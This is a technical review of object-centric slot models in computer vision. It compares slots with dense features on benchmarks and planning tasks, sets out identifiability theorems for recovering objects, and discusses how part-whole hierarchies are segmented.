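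Dey and colleagues also tested the masks separately from the slot vectors. They kept FT-DINOSAUR's seven masks but replaced each slot vector with the average of the DINOv2 features inside its mask. The CV-Bench score rose from 55.5 to 58.5, almost as high as with the full grid of features, so the masks were good enough for most of these questions and the slot vectors had lost information. The same replacement made little difference on CV-Bench for a version of DINOSAUR with a fixed encoder, which suggests that using slots doesn't have to cause this loss. DINOSAUR's masks are worse than FT-DINOSAUR's, and averages taken inside them scored only about 56, so better masks do help when the features stay the same.

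Dey and colleagues also compared slots with the probe that Li and colleagues used to judge whether two patches belong to the same object. For slots, they counted two patches as part of the same object if both were in the same slot. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements on 500 COCO photographs.

| Method | Large objects | Medium objects | Small objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense features with the probe | 71.1 | 79.6 | 79.2 |
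| FT-DINOSAUR | 75.4 | 76.9 | 69.8 |
| DINOSAUR | 68.3 | 76.7 | 74.7 |
| GLASS, another slot method | 69.0 | 67.2 | 62.1 |

The comparison was uneven because the probe was trained on labelled masks from another dataset, while the slots had no comparable training in what to group. The result shows that dense features contain a lot of information about objects, which labels can help extract, but not that dense features divide a scene better by themselves. FT-DINOSAUR's lead on large objects also fits Singal's finding that the signal in dense features fades with distance.

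Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026), in *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*, found similar gaps but judged them more favourably. On GQA, a set of questions about photographs, their best model scored 53.9% with seven slots, compared with 57.8% for 196 patch vectors. A language model given random noise instead of a picture scored 38.2%. The slots therefore kept about 80% of the benefit of seeing the picture while using under 4% as many vectors. Whether that result is competitive depends on how important it is to use fewer vectors.

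Singh and colleagues also object to scoring masks and answers separately, since a model can answer correctly using the wrong slot. Their combined measure scores a wrong answer as zero. If the answer is right, the measure finds the slots that most influenced it and scores how well their masks overlap the relevant objects. A model that correctly answers that the ring is gold would score poorly if it had relied on a slot that mostly covers the hand.

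Objects can also help choose which parts of a picture to give a language model, without condensing anything into slots. Dey and colleagues blacked out everything in a picture that the question didn't mention, which raised the POPE score of one dense-feature model, Qwen-2.5-VL, from 78.7 to 81.9.

### New combinations

Slots look better when the model that uses them is small and its training examples are limited. Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, generated scenes with three to six objects in three styles and kept 20% of the possible property combinations for testing. For instance, a model might train on red cubes and blue spheres, then answer questions about blue cubes.

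Slots had their biggest advantage in a style called CLEVRTex. With a small question-answering network, seven slots gave 71.1% accuracy and 256 dense vectors gave 58.8%. A larger network reduced the gap from 12.3 points to 3.0. When training covered more of the possible combinations, the larger network did 2.9 points better with dense features than with slots. In the other two styles, slots were never more than 1.6 points ahead of the same dense features.

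The set-up also favours slots in some ways. Kapl and colleagues trained the slot models on pictures from each dataset, but took the dense features from a general model that they left unchanged. Seven slots are also exactly enough for six objects and a background, and such an exact match would be rare in an everyday scene such as a kitchen.

### Planning with slots

In *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated agent that has to push a T-shaped block into position. A world model predicts how the slots will change after each possible series of actions, and the agent chooses actions that should bring the slots close to those of a picture of the goal.

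Nazirjonov and colleagues varied slot quality by using the same slot model at different points in its training, and kept the planning method fixed. Success correlated strongly with mask quality (0.96 for FG-ARI and 0.94 for mBO) and levelled off once the slots were good. Singh and colleagues, by contrast, consider scores for finding objects a poor guide to usefulness. The two results are compatible because Singh and colleagues compared different slot methods, which can differ in the quality of their vectors as well as their masks.

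The agent succeeded 84.7% of the time with well-separated slots and 74.7% of the time with slots that mixed objects with the background. But with the poorer slots it did about as well, at 85.3%, when it also received information about its own position and the world model had an extra training task.

In a second task, in which a robot arm has to move a cube, the mask scores were less informative because the large arm dominated them and the small cube barely affected them. The slot model also put the arm and its shadow into one slot. An annotator would presumably have separated them, but the shadow moves with the arm, so treating them as one may do little harm to a planner.

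Nazirjonov and colleagues then changed the colours, sizes and shapes in the scenes. The slot-based planner performed best overall, followed closely by a planner based on dense features. A planner that had learned its features from scratch did much worse, and all three failed when an object's shape changed. The researchers attribute much of the two better planners' robustness to the pretrained features they share.

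Spieler, Villar-Corrales and Behnke (2026) report in *Slot-MPC* that slots help more on harder tasks. When they replaced slots with a representation that doesn't separate objects, success at stacking blocks fell from 42% to 20%, and success at the Square task fell from 22% to 4%. Success at pressing a button and pulling a lever hardly changed. Each figure comes from 50 attempts, so small differences mean little. Their planner took about 0.4 seconds per step, compared with 144 seconds for one using dense features. Part of the speedup came from a faster way of searching for actions, but even with a slower search, the slot-based planner took only about 4 seconds per step.

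Other planners have gained less. ObjectZero performed about as well as the planner it extends, which has no slots (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov, 2026, *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search*). A later system, COMET, learned faster than its rivals on average across eight tasks (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues, 2026, *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search*). It wasn't the best at lifting a block, probably because its slot model sometimes merged the block with the background.

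### Whose objects are the labelled ones?

A match with labelled masks shows that a model can draw the boundaries somebody chose. In MOVi, that choice follows from how the scenes were made, since each scanned item counts as one object. In photographs, the people who design and carry out the annotation decide what counts as one object, and they can reasonably disagree.

On COCO, SAM's mBO of 56.9 is far above FT-DINOSAUR's 36.3, so it usually has a mask that fits each labelled object well. But SAM scores only 10.9 on panoptic quality, which also penalises surplus masks, while FT-DINOSAUR scores 23.9. SAM probably outlines many things that COCO's annotators didn't label separately, such as parts of objects. Some of those extra masks may be what another person would want, but they still lower its panoptic quality.

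Labels can also leave out objects that people value. COCO's annotators outlined people, ties and handbags, but they had no category for rings. A model therefore gets the same COCO score whether it puts a grandmother's wedding ring in the same slot as her hand or in a slot of its own.

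## When can the true objects provably be recovered from data?

Theorists study whether the pictures alone determine the objects, which comparing a model's masks with people's labels can't settle. They assume that some process produced the pictures from separate objects, then look for conditions under which any model that fits the pictures must recover those objects. These conditions don't establish whether a person would recognise the objects in the assumed process.

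A latent variable is an unobserved quantity, such as an object's position or colour. The generator is the function that turns latent variables into a picture. The latent variables are identifiable if the data and the assumptions together determine them, except for specified harmless changes.

### Why fitting the data is not enough

Suppose a kitchen contains only a pot and a jug, and each has one latent variable, which is its brightness relative to the average. Call these z₁ and z₂, and let them vary independently, each with a standard normal distribution. A camera with two pixels records the pot in one and the jug in the other, so x₁ = z₁ and x₂ = z₂. Now define two other variables:

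u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The numbers u₁ and u₂ are also independent and have the same normal distribution as x₁ and x₂. A generator that computes x₁ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and x₂ = (u₁ − u₂)/√2 therefore produces the same pictures as the original, equally often. A model that learns u₁ and u₂ reconstructs every picture perfectly, but changing either number alters both the pot and the jug. More pictures wouldn't reveal the mistake, because both generators would produce them equally often.

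The same thing can happen with any generator f. If h is an invertible function that scrambles the latent variables, a generator that first unscrambles them and then applies f will fit the data just as well. Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, trace the general impossibility result to Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) and Locatello and colleagues (2019). To get round this result, theorists have to rule out most of the alternatives in advance by restricting the generator, restricting how the latent variables vary, or using extra information such as several views of a scene or records of interventions on it.

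### What counts as recovering the objects

Brady and colleagues describe a scene of K objects with K true slots z₁, …, z_K, each containing M numbers. The generator f turns them into a picture x, and the model turns x into learned slots ẑ₁, …, ẑ_K. The model has slot identifiability if, for every true slot k, there is exactly one learned slot j and a function hₖ such that

ẑⱼ = hₖ(zₖ) for every possible scene.

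The function hₖ has to be a diffeomorphism, meaning it is smooth and has a smooth inverse. Each learned slot therefore holds all the information about one object and none about the others.

The definition doesn't depend on the order of the slots or on how each slot encodes its object. In the two-pixel kitchen, a model with ẑ₁ = z₂³ + z₂ and ẑ₂ = −z₁ has fully recovered the objects, while one that learned u₁ and u₂ has not. The definition also doesn't require a slot to encode an object's properties separately, so a model could meet it without any single number that stands for the ring's colour.

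### Compositionality and irreducibility

Brady and colleagues place two conditions on the generator. Let Iₖ(z) be the set of pixels that would change if slot k changed slightly:

Iₖ(z) = {n : ∂fₙ/∂zₖ(z) ≠ 0}

The generator is compositional if, in every scene, each pixel depends on at most one slot. Which pixels depend on which slot can differ from scene to scene, since objects move.

Compositionality alone does not determine which latent variables belong in the same slot. Suppose a picture has four pixels, each showing one of the latent variables a, b, c and d. Putting a and b in one slot and c and d in another gives a compositional generator, but so does pairing a with c and b with d, because nothing in the pictures ties a to b.

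The other condition, irreducibility, supplies the tie by requiring the parts of an object to share information. It uses the Jacobian, a table with a row for each pixel and a column for each latent variable, whose entries show how fast the pixel changes with the variable. The rank of a group of rows is the number of independent ways in which those pixels can change. A generator is irreducible if, however someone divides an object's pixels into two groups S₁ and S₂,

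rank J(S₁ ∪ S₂) < rank J(S₁) + rank J(S₂).

For example, an object with latent variables a and b might have three pixels with the values a, b and a + b. Their rows in the Jacobian are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), which have rank 2 together. Any division of the pixels into two groups puts one pixel in one group and two in the other, with ranks 1 and 2. These ranks add up to 3, which is more than the object's rank of 2, so the object is irreducible. If a second object has pixels c, d and c + d, a model can no longer pair a with c, because the pixel a + b would then depend on two slots.

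An object can still be split into separate parts even if every latent variable affects every pixel. If the object had only the pixels a + b and a − b, both variables would affect both pixels, but each pixel would have rank 1, and these ranks add up to exactly 2, the rank of the whole object.

In an ordinary picture, the parts of an object share information such as its position. The handle and the body of a pot both carry information about where the pot is. Brady and colleagues chose a condition based on this kind of shared information because statistical dependence can be misleading. Seeing a coffee cup makes it more likely that a table is also present, but the cup and the table are two objects.

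### The theorem and its proof

The theorem assumes that the true generator is a compositional and irreducible diffeomorphism. If the model is also a diffeomorphism and its decoder is compositional, it has slot identifiability. The objects can be correlated, as when pots are usually near stoves, but every combination of latent values has to be possible. This condition would fail if the ring were on the grandmother's finger in every picture.

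The proof is by contradiction and uses the fact that any group of pixels has the same rank under the learned decoder as under the true generator. This holds because the learned latent variables are an invertible function of the true ones.

Suppose object A has pixel values a, b and a + b, and object B has pixel values c, d and c + d, so two numbers determine each object. Suppose also that one learned slot, which holds two numbers as well, affects pixels of both objects.

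1. If the slot affects all of A and at least one pixel of B, those pixels can change in at least three independent ways, two for A and one for B. Two numbers can't produce three independent changes, so this is impossible.
2. If the slot affects only some of A's pixels, other slots have to produce the rest. Because the learned decoder is compositional, the two groups of pixels depend on different learned slots, so their ranks must add up to the rank of A, which is 2. But A is irreducible, so the ranks must add up to more than 2. This is impossible too.
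3. Each learned slot therefore affects the pixels of only one object. There are as many learned slots as objects, and every object needs at least one, so they pair off.
4. It remains to rule out a learned slot for A that also changes when B changes. Any change in a slot changes some of its pixels, because otherwise the decoder would not be invertible. A's pixels would then depend on B, which contradicts the compositionality of the true generator.

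The argument depends on the number of dimensions. If the learned slot in step 1 had three numbers, it could hold all of A and part of B without contradiction. The theorem therefore requires the model to have exactly as many latent dimensions as the generator, but nobody knows how many the generator has for a real image, such as a photograph of a kitchen.

### Testing the theorem

To use the theorem in training, Brady and colleagues needed a measure of how far a decoder is from being compositional. Their compositional contrast multiplies the effects of each pair of slots on each pixel and adds up the results:

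C = Σₙ Σₖ<ⱼ ‖∂fₙ/∂zₖ‖ ‖∂fₙ/∂zⱼ‖

The contrast is zero only if no pixel depends on more than one slot. In the two-pixel kitchen, it is 0 for the original generator and 1 for the scrambled one. A model provably has slot identifiability if its reconstruction error and contrast are both zero and the true generator meets the theorem's conditions.

They then trained 180 models on synthetic data with two, three or five slots, using six weights for the contrast and ten random seeds. The data were numbers rather than pictures. For each slot, a small network turned three latent numbers into 20 observed ones, and no observed number was shared between slots.

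The models' slot identifiability score is an average over learned slots. Each learned slot is paired with a true slot, and R², the share of variation that a prediction accounts for, measures how well it predicts that true slot. The learned slot's highest R² on any other true slot is then subtracted, and the score is the average of these differences. For example, if a slot paired with the ring predicts the ring with an R² of 0.95 and the hand with an R² of 0.20, the difference is 0.75.

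Every model with low reconstruction error and low contrast had a high score, and models that reconstructed the data without reducing the contrast did worse. The trend was similar when the latent variables were correlated. These results are good evidence that the theorem can guide training, although the data were designed to meet its assumptions.

Brady and colleagues also trained Slot Attention, MONet and a simpler autoencoder on images of two to four coloured shapes (sprites). None of these models minimises the contrast directly, but those with lower contrast and lower reconstruction error tended to have higher slot identifiability scores. The theory therefore has some predictive value for existing methods.

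The sprite models broke the rule about dimensions because each slot had 16 numbers, although only five properties described a sprite. The learned slots carried some information about other objects, and Brady and colleagues suggest that the decoder doesn't use this information to draw the picture. If so, a slot for the ring could have a perfect mask and still contain information about the hand, which might cause errors in another program that reads the slot.

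Real scenes break the assumptions in other ways. A pixel on a polished copper pot may show a reflection of the grandmother's apron, and a pixel on a glass lid shows both the lid and the soup beneath it. A pixel at the edge where her hand partly hides the pot can depend on both. Interchangeable slots also cause a technical difficulty, because the generator isn't invertible if swapping two slots leaves the picture unchanged. Brady and colleagues expect that the theorem can be adapted to this.

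### Allowing objects to interact

In *Interaction Asymmetry*, Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024) replaced the ban on shared pixels with the weaker requirement that parts of one object interact in more complex ways than parts of different objects. In their example, a car can move without changing the street around it, but its front half can't move without its back half if it is to remain a car. They intend the principle to cover concepts in general, including attributes and events, though their experiments concern objects.

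Here, the order of an interaction measures its complexity. Two latent variables have no interaction (order 0) if they never affect the same pixel. Their interaction is of at most order 1 if both can affect a pixel but neither changes how the pixel responds to the other. In general, an interaction is of at most order n, for n of 1 or more, if every partial derivative of order n + 1 that involves both variables is zero. The table shows how this works for latent variables a and b from different objects.

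| How the pixels depend on a and b | Mixed derivatives | Order |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel is a and another is b | No pixel depends on both | 0 |
| One pixel is a² + b | ∂²/∂a∂b is 0 | 1 |
| One pixel is ab | ∂²/∂a∂b is 1, all higher ones are 0 | 2 |
| One pixel is a²b | ∂³/∂a²∂b is 2, all higher ones are 0 | 3 |

A simple reflection might be of order 2, with the shininess of the pot multiplying the brightness of the apron.

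The formal assumption is that, for some n, different slots interact at most at order n, while the two parts of any single slot, however it is split, interact at order n + 1. This must still hold after the numbers within a slot are mixed linearly, because otherwise a change of notation could create or destroy an object. Another assumption, a rank condition called sufficient independence, limits how far the derivatives for different slots can duplicate one another.

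With these assumptions, Brady and colleagues proved two theorems for n = 0, 1 and 2. They expect the same strategy to work for larger n, but the derivatives become very tedious.

Their disentanglement theorem covers scenes like those in the data. If a model is invertible on those scenes and its slots interact at most at order n, it recovers the true slots up to reordering and re-coding. If the model instead spread one object over two slots, the decoder would have to reproduce an interaction of order n + 1 between them, which it can't do. A re-coding could otherwise remove that interaction, but the extra conditions rule this out.

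The data no longer have to include every combination of latent values, but they must fill out a connected region of the latent space. Data in which a ring always moved exactly with the finger would still not meet this condition, because their positions would never vary separately.

### New combinations of objects

The other theorem covers combinations of objects that the model has never seen together. If the generator and the decoder both have interactions of at most order n everywhere, a model that has recovered the slots on familiar scenes also represents these new combinations correctly.

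This works because the restriction gives the generator a simple form:

f(z) = Σₖ fᵏ(zₖ) + a polynomial of degree at most n

The functions fᵏ process each slot separately, and the polynomial contains the interactions between slots. When n = 2, the pixel's response to a latent variable a of the pot can change only linearly with a latent variable b of the jug, so the responses at two values of b determine the response at every other value. If the response is 2 when b is 0 and 5 when b is 1, then it must be 14 when b is 4, even if b never exceeded 1 in training. Without some restriction of this kind, the generator could do anything outside the region covered in training.

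The theorem covers new combinations of slots, not new combinations of properties within a slot. A model that has seen blue cubes and red spheres separately could handle the two together, but it would have no guarantee for blue cubes if it had seen only red ones. Kapl and colleagues tested new combinations of properties in the question-answering experiments where slots had only a modest and uneven advantage, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the theorem. Brady and colleagues did not test the theorem, and they regard keeping a trained model well behaved on unfamiliar combinations as a separate practical problem.

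### How the earlier results fit in

The 2023 theorem is the case n = 0. Compositionality means that different slots don't interact at all. Brady and colleagues show that irreducibility is equivalent to having order-1 interactions within each slot under every linear re-coding.

The case n = 1 covers additive decoders, which Lachapelle and colleagues studied in 2023. An additive decoder draws a separate picture from each slot and adds the pictures together, pixel by pixel:

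f(z) = Σₖ fᵏ(zₖ)

In an additive decoder, several slots can contribute to a pixel, but none can change how the pixel responds to the others. Lachapelle and colleagues also required the contributions to be sufficiently nonlinear, a condition on their first and second derivatives. Their assumptions imply those of interaction asymmetry and are probably stronger. Slot Attention's broadcast decoder is nearly additive, but its masks must sum to 1 at each pixel, so one slot can reduce another's share.

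With n = 2, objects can interact directly, which neither earlier result allows. Occlusion remains a problem, though. Suppose a hand at position a covers a share m(a) of a pixel and the ring behind it has brightness b. If the hand's own brightness is c, the pixel shows

m(a)c + (1 − m(a))b.

As the hand moves across the pixel, m(a) goes from 0 to 1 and then stays there. No polynomial behaves like this, so m has non-zero derivatives of every order. So does the interaction between a and b, which means no finite n is large enough. The theorems therefore don't cover one of the most common ways objects affect each other's appearance.

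### What happened on CLEVR6

Brady and colleagues built a model designed to approximately meet the theorem's two requirements. Its encoder and decoder are both Transformers. One penalty discourages the model from using more latent dimensions than necessary. Another discourages pixels from drawing on several slots, by adding up the products of each pixel's attention to different slots. This second penalty is 0.25 for a pixel that attends equally to two slots, 0.09 for one with a 90–10 split, and zero for one that attends to a single slot.

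They tested it on sprites and on CLEVR6, whose solids cast shadows and reflect one another. J-ARI is the adjusted Rand index after assigning each pixel to the slot that affects it most. The Jacobian interaction score (JIS) measures how fully the slots are separated. For each pixel, it takes the largest share of the total effect that comes from any one slot, then averages these shares over the picture. If three slots account for 80%, 10% and 10% of the effect on a pixel, that pixel contributes 0.8. The table gives CLEVR6 averages over three training runs, as percentages.

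| Encoder | Decoder | Penalties | J-ARI | JIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention | Broadcast | None | 97.0 | 95.3 |
| Slot Attention | Transformer | None | 95.4 | 63.1 |
| Transformer | Transformer | None | 92.7 | 54.8 |
| Transformer | Transformer | Interaction only | 79.2 | 51.6 |
| Transformer | Transformer | Capacity only | 96.6 | 80.3 |
| Transformer | Transformer | Both | 96.5 | 83.8 |

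Replacing Slot Attention's broadcast decoder with a Transformer lowered its JIS from 95.3 to 63.1, but its J-ARI by only 1.6 points. The right slot still had the most influence on nearly every pixel, but other slots had much more influence than before. On sprites, the same change lowered the JIS from 91.4 to 73.6 and left J-ARI about the same. A mask score can therefore miss a serious failure to separate the slots. This is a reason for caution about models such as SLATE and the Transformer version of DINOSAUR, because most of the evidence that they separate objects comes from masks.

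A higher JIS isn't always better. In a scene with reflections, some pixels depend on two objects, so the correct score is below 100 by an unknown amount. The broadcast decoder had nearly perfect separation but failed to draw the reflections, whereas the Transformer with both penalties drew them.

The results also support the interaction penalty less than the capacity penalty. Penalising capacity alone raised the JIS from 54.8 to 80.3, and adding the interaction penalty raised it to 83.8. The interaction penalty alone made both scores worse on CLEVR6, though it helped on sprites. Brady and colleagues found that the capacity penalty can also reduce interactions, which may partly explain this. The capacity penalty's larger effect also fits the proof of the 2023 theorem, in which spare dimensions would let a slot hold parts of two objects.

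### Restricting the slots instead of the generator

In *Identifiable Object-Centric Representation Learning via Probabilistic Slot Attention*, Kori, Locatello and colleagues (2024) instead made assumptions about how slots vary from scene to scene, partly because the compositional contrast is so computationally demanding. They estimated that using it to train a network with only 500,000 parameters would take at least 125 gigabytes of graphics memory for a batch of 32 pictures.

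Their method, probabilistic slot attention, gives each slot a Gaussian distribution with its own centre μₖ, spread σₖ and weight πₖ. In each round, slot k receives a share of patch n in proportion to

πₖ N(kₙ; qₖ, σₖ²),

where kₙ is the patch's key, qₖ is the query computed from the slot's centre, and N is the Gaussian density. The method then updates the centres, spreads and weights, and repeats. A slot whose weight falls close to zero is probably unnecessary, so the method can drop it, which helps with the problem of choosing the number of slots.

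Each picture thus yields a mixture of K Gaussians, and the mixtures from all the pictures are pooled into one large mixture, the assumed distribution of slots. Kori and colleagues also assume that the generator is piecewise affine, or made of flat pieces joined together, and very nearly one-to-one. They proved that the slots are then identifiable up to their order and an affine map, which can stretch, rotate, skew or shift them but not bend them. An affine map turns a Gaussian into another Gaussian, while a curved one generally doesn't, so assuming a Gaussian mixture leaves less freedom than the earlier theorems do.

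A test of this used synthetic data with five clusters of points in a plane, where each example contained points from three of them. Across five training runs, the method recovered the same arrangement of clusters, apart from the rotations, shifts, skews and flips that the theorem allows. After the best affine match, the correlation between slots averaged 0.93.

The agreement was weaker on pictures. Kori and colleagues couldn't use the true latent variables for CLEVR or Objects-Room, a set of simple rooms containing a few objects, so they compared training runs with one another. The table shows the same correlation for each method, with and without an additive decoder.

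| Method | Additive decoder? | CLEVR | Objects-Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention | Yes | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Probabilistic slot attention | Yes | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Slot Attention | No | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Probabilistic slot attention | No | 0.56 | 0.37 |

The advantage is largest without an additive decoder. This supports the idea that assumptions about slots can partly replace assumptions about the decoder, although combining the two worked best. But agreement between runs is weaker evidence than a comparison with true objects, since every run could put the ring and the hand in the same slot. Agreement was also far from complete on CLEVR, where one run's slots accounted for about 36% of the variation in another's, compared with 15% for Slot Attention.

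### Using several viewpoints

None of these single-picture results properly covers hidden objects. If a jug stands in front of an orange object, several shapes may fit the part that remains visible, and no assumption about slots can determine which one is there. *Identifiable Object Representations under Spatial Ambiguities* (Kori, Toni and Glocker, 2025) therefore extends probabilistic slot attention to several pictures of the same scene. In one of its illustrations, an object could be a cube in two views, and only a third view shows that it is a pyramid.

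Their model, VISA, estimates the viewpoint of each picture and uses it to transform all the pictures into a shared frame of reference. It finds slots in each picture separately, matches them across pictures and averages the matched slots. The slot weights determine how much each view counts, so a view in which the jug is completely hidden contributes almost nothing to the jug's slot. The method doesn't need recorded camera positions.

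The guarantee is again up to order and an affine map, and it covers objects that are partly or fully hidden in some views. It assumes viewpoint sufficiency, which means that every object is visible in at least one view. This is reasonable for a robot that can walk around the kitchen table, but less so for a fixed camera. The assumption also doesn't require the views to show every side of an object. The pyramid was visible in the two views that made it look like a cube, so meeting the assumption may not be enough to learn an object's shape in practice.

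### Separating properties within a slot

Slot identifiability still leaves an object's colour and shape mixed together in its slot. *LinSlot* (Gandhi, Giri and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by assuming that each slot is a sum of contributions from separate attributes, plus a constant and some noise. Changing an object from red to blue then adds the same vector to its slot, whatever the object's shape.

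Each attribute follows a mixture of Gaussians, with one Gaussian for each possible value. Gandhi and colleagues state an informal theorem that the attributes are identifiable up to order and a shift, provided their contributions are piecewise affine and the slot has enough dimensions to hold them. The theorem also requires that no attribute has exactly as many possible values as two others have combinations. With two colours, three shapes and six sizes, for example, the six sizes could presumably be confused with the six combinations of colour and shape.

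The theorem assumes the slots are given. It could help a system read the colour of a ring that has its own slot, but if the ring shares a slot with the hand, the system would describe the attributes of the two together.

The table compares the main results. "Re-coding" means a smooth, invertible change within each slot.

| Approach | Main assumptions | Guarantee | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
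| Compositionality and irreducibility | Each pixel depends on at most one slot, and no object splits into independent parts | Recovers slots up to order and re-coding | Reflections, translucency, occlusion, surplus latent dimensions |
| Additive decoders | Each pixel is a sum of separate, sufficiently nonlinear contributions | The same, and extends to new combinations of slots if the decoder stays additive | Occlusion, and reflections or translucency in which one object's contribution multiplies another's |
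| Interaction asymmetry | Interactions are more complex within slots than between them, and at most of order 2 between them | The same, and extends to new combinations if the limit on interactions still holds | Occlusion, more complex reflections, surplus latent dimensions, objects that never vary separately |
| Probabilistic slot attention | Slots follow a mixture of Gaussians, and the generator is piecewise affine and nearly one-to-one | Recovers slots up to order and an affine map | Occlusion, slots that don't fit the mixture, a generator of a different form |
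| Several viewpoints | As for probabilistic slot attention, and every object is visible in some view | The same, including for objects hidden in some views | An object hidden in every view |
| LinSlot | Each slot is a sum of attribute contributions | Recovers attributes up to order and a shift, given the slots | Slots that mix objects, attributes that don't combine by addition |

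## What do the identifiability theorems leave undecided?

The identifiability theorems assume a world already divided into slots and show that a model can find that division, but not that the slots are people, rings or pots. Brady and colleagues' 2023 theorem assumes that every scene comes from a fixed number of slots, and the later theorems on interaction asymmetry start from much the same assumption. The conditions of compositionality and irreducibility are meant to capture what people intuitively mean by an object. Where the conditions and the intuition differ, the guarantee covers the division that meets the conditions.

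### Two cups and a lamp

Suppose a picture shows two cups, each covering three pixels. Each cup has a position p and a brightness b, and the first cup's pixels have the values

p₁ + b₁, p₁ + 2b₁ and p₁ + 3b₁.

The second cup follows the same pattern with p₂ and b₂. The table shows the rows of the Jacobian when each cup has its own lamp and when a single lamp sets both brightnesses to b.

| | Two lamps (p₁, b₁, p₂, b₂) | One lamp (p₁, p₂, b) |
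|---|---|---|
| Cup 1 | (1,1,0,0), (1,2,0,0), (1,3,0,0) | (1,0,1), (1,0,2), (1,0,3) |
| Cup 2 | (0,0,1,1), (0,0,1,2), (0,0,1,3) | (0,1,1), (0,1,2), (0,1,3) |
| Rank of each cup | 2 | 2 |
| Rank of both cups together | 4 | 3 |
| Number of objects | 2 | 1 |

With two lamps, the joint rank is 4, the sum of the cups' separate ranks (2 + 2), so the cups share no information and count as two objects. With one lamp, the joint rank is 3, which is less than 4. Every other way of dividing the six pixels into two groups also gives ranks that add up to more than 3, so the pair is irreducible and counts as one object. A model can't separate the cups by storing the lamp's brightness with one of them, because the other cup's pixels would then depend on both slots. But the cups still move separately, which most people would take as good evidence that there are two.

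The tie between the brightnesses has to be exact. The theorem allows correlated latent variables, so two lamps that usually brighten together still give two cups. In practice, the difference may be hard to learn. If the two brightnesses never differ by more than 0.01, a model with three latent variables can reproduce every pixel to within 0.005, and using a fourth would barely reduce the training error.

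The number of objects can also depend on the theorem. Interaction asymmetry, as Brady and colleagues define it, allows slots to interact. If its other assumptions hold, the lamp could have its own slot, and a similar scene would contain two cups and a lamp. *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2024) similarly argues that, in research on recovering hidden causes, how finely a method can identify latent variables depends mainly on the strength of its assumptions and much less on the choice of algorithm.

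### Hands, people and families

People divide the same scene into objects at several levels. A hand is part of a grandmother, who is part of a family, and someone may care about any of the three. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that whether a tree counts as one object, or each branch and leaf counts separately, depends partly on the task.

The rank condition gives one division regardless of the task, and that division depends on what varies in the data. In the table below, each part covers enough pixels for its rank to equal the number of latent variables that affect it.

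| What varies between pictures | Rank of each part | Sum of ranks | Joint rank | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The grandmother sits still, moving only her head and one hand | 1 | 2 | 2 | Her head and her hand |
| She also moves around the kitchen | 2 | 4 | 3 | Head and hand together |
| Three grandchildren move about separately | 1 | 3 | 3 | Each child |
| The children dance in a ring, and each also waves | 2 | 6 | 4 | All three together |

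In the first row, the rest of the grandmother's body looks the same in every picture, so it has no latent variable and belongs to no slot. The same would be true of a clock that never moved or changed appearance, however much the family valued it. If only the camera moves in a video of the kitchen, every pixel depends on the camera's position, so the whole kitchen counts as one object.

The 2023 theorem can't cover representations that include objects at several levels at once, because its compositionality condition allows each pixel only one slot. A pixel on the grandmother's hand would need two, one for the hand and one for the grandmother. Brady and colleagues leave part-whole hierarchies to future work and expect that handling them would require changing the condition.

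### Letting the user choose

One practical response is to offer several answers. SAM returns three masks for a single click because the click may be ambiguous. A click on a shirt, for example, could mean the shirt or the person wearing it. *Segment Anything* (2023) explains that a model with one output would average the valid masks. SAM is therefore trained to produce three, and only the mask with the smallest error affects the training, so the other two are free to fit different readings of the click. The paper reports that three masks cover most common cases, since nested masks rarely have more than three levels: whole, part and subpart.

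Three masks can still be too few for one click. *Segment Anything Model for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) gives the example of a click on dead tissue inside a brain tumour, where the user might want that tissue, the entire tumour, one hemisphere, the brain or the head. SAM gives each mask a confidence score, but the score estimates how accurate the mask is, not whether it is the one the user meant.

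Yu, Darrell and Wang (2025), in *UnSAMv2*, replace the three masks with a continuous setting, like a slider. To train the model, they build sets of nested masks from unlabelled pictures and give each mask a score based on its area A:

g = 0.1 + 0.9 × (√A − √A_min) / (√A_max − √A_min)

A_min and A_max are the areas of the smallest and largest masks in the set. If the masks for the grandmother include her ring at 100 pixels, her hand at 2,500 and her whole body at 10,000, their scores are 0.1, 0.5 and 1. A user then clicks on a point and chooses a score.

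After one click, Yu and colleagues' model had an average overlap of 73.1% with the correct mask, compared with 58.0% for SAM-2, the model they started from. They used only 6,000 unlabelled pictures, but SAM-2 had already learned from human masks, so the result doesn't show that unlabelled pictures are enough. A mask's score also depends on the picture. In a close-up where the hand is the largest mask, the hand's score rises from 0.5 to 1. When a language model chose the score from a user's phrase, the overlap was 47.3%, compared with 40.4% for the best earlier system they tested.

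People can also disagree about what a phrase covers. *SAM 3* (2025) keeps three annotators' answers separate for one of its test sets because a phrase can have more than one valid reading. Annotators could reject concepts they considered too vague, such as "sunlight".

### Learning parts and wholes

Other researchers have built several levels into slot models. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues compared two such designs. The top-down model finds seven object slots and then divides each object's region among four part slots. The bottom-up model finds 32 part slots first and groups them into seven objects.

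Neither model found many of the parts that people had labelled in the PACO dataset. The top-down model found 2.21% of them and the bottom-up model 1.74%, counting a part as found if the overlap was at least half. When a model found both a part and the object it belonged to, it linked them correctly at least 96% of the time, but this applied to fewer than 1% of the labelled parts.

The top-down model answered 48.41% of questions about photographs correctly, slightly more than the 47.45% for an ordinary seven-slot model. But an ordinary model with 35 slots, the same total as the top-down model, reached 48.09%, so much of the improvement may come from having more slots.

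*A Hyperbolic Perspective on Hierarchical Structure in Object-Centric Scene Representations* (2026) builds a hierarchy from ordinary slots. It compares divisions of a picture into different numbers of slots and makes each smaller region the child of the larger region that best contains it. Because every smaller region gets a parent, even if no larger region contains it well, the procedure produces a hierarchy for any picture. The existence of a hierarchy is therefore not evidence that the model has learned about parts.

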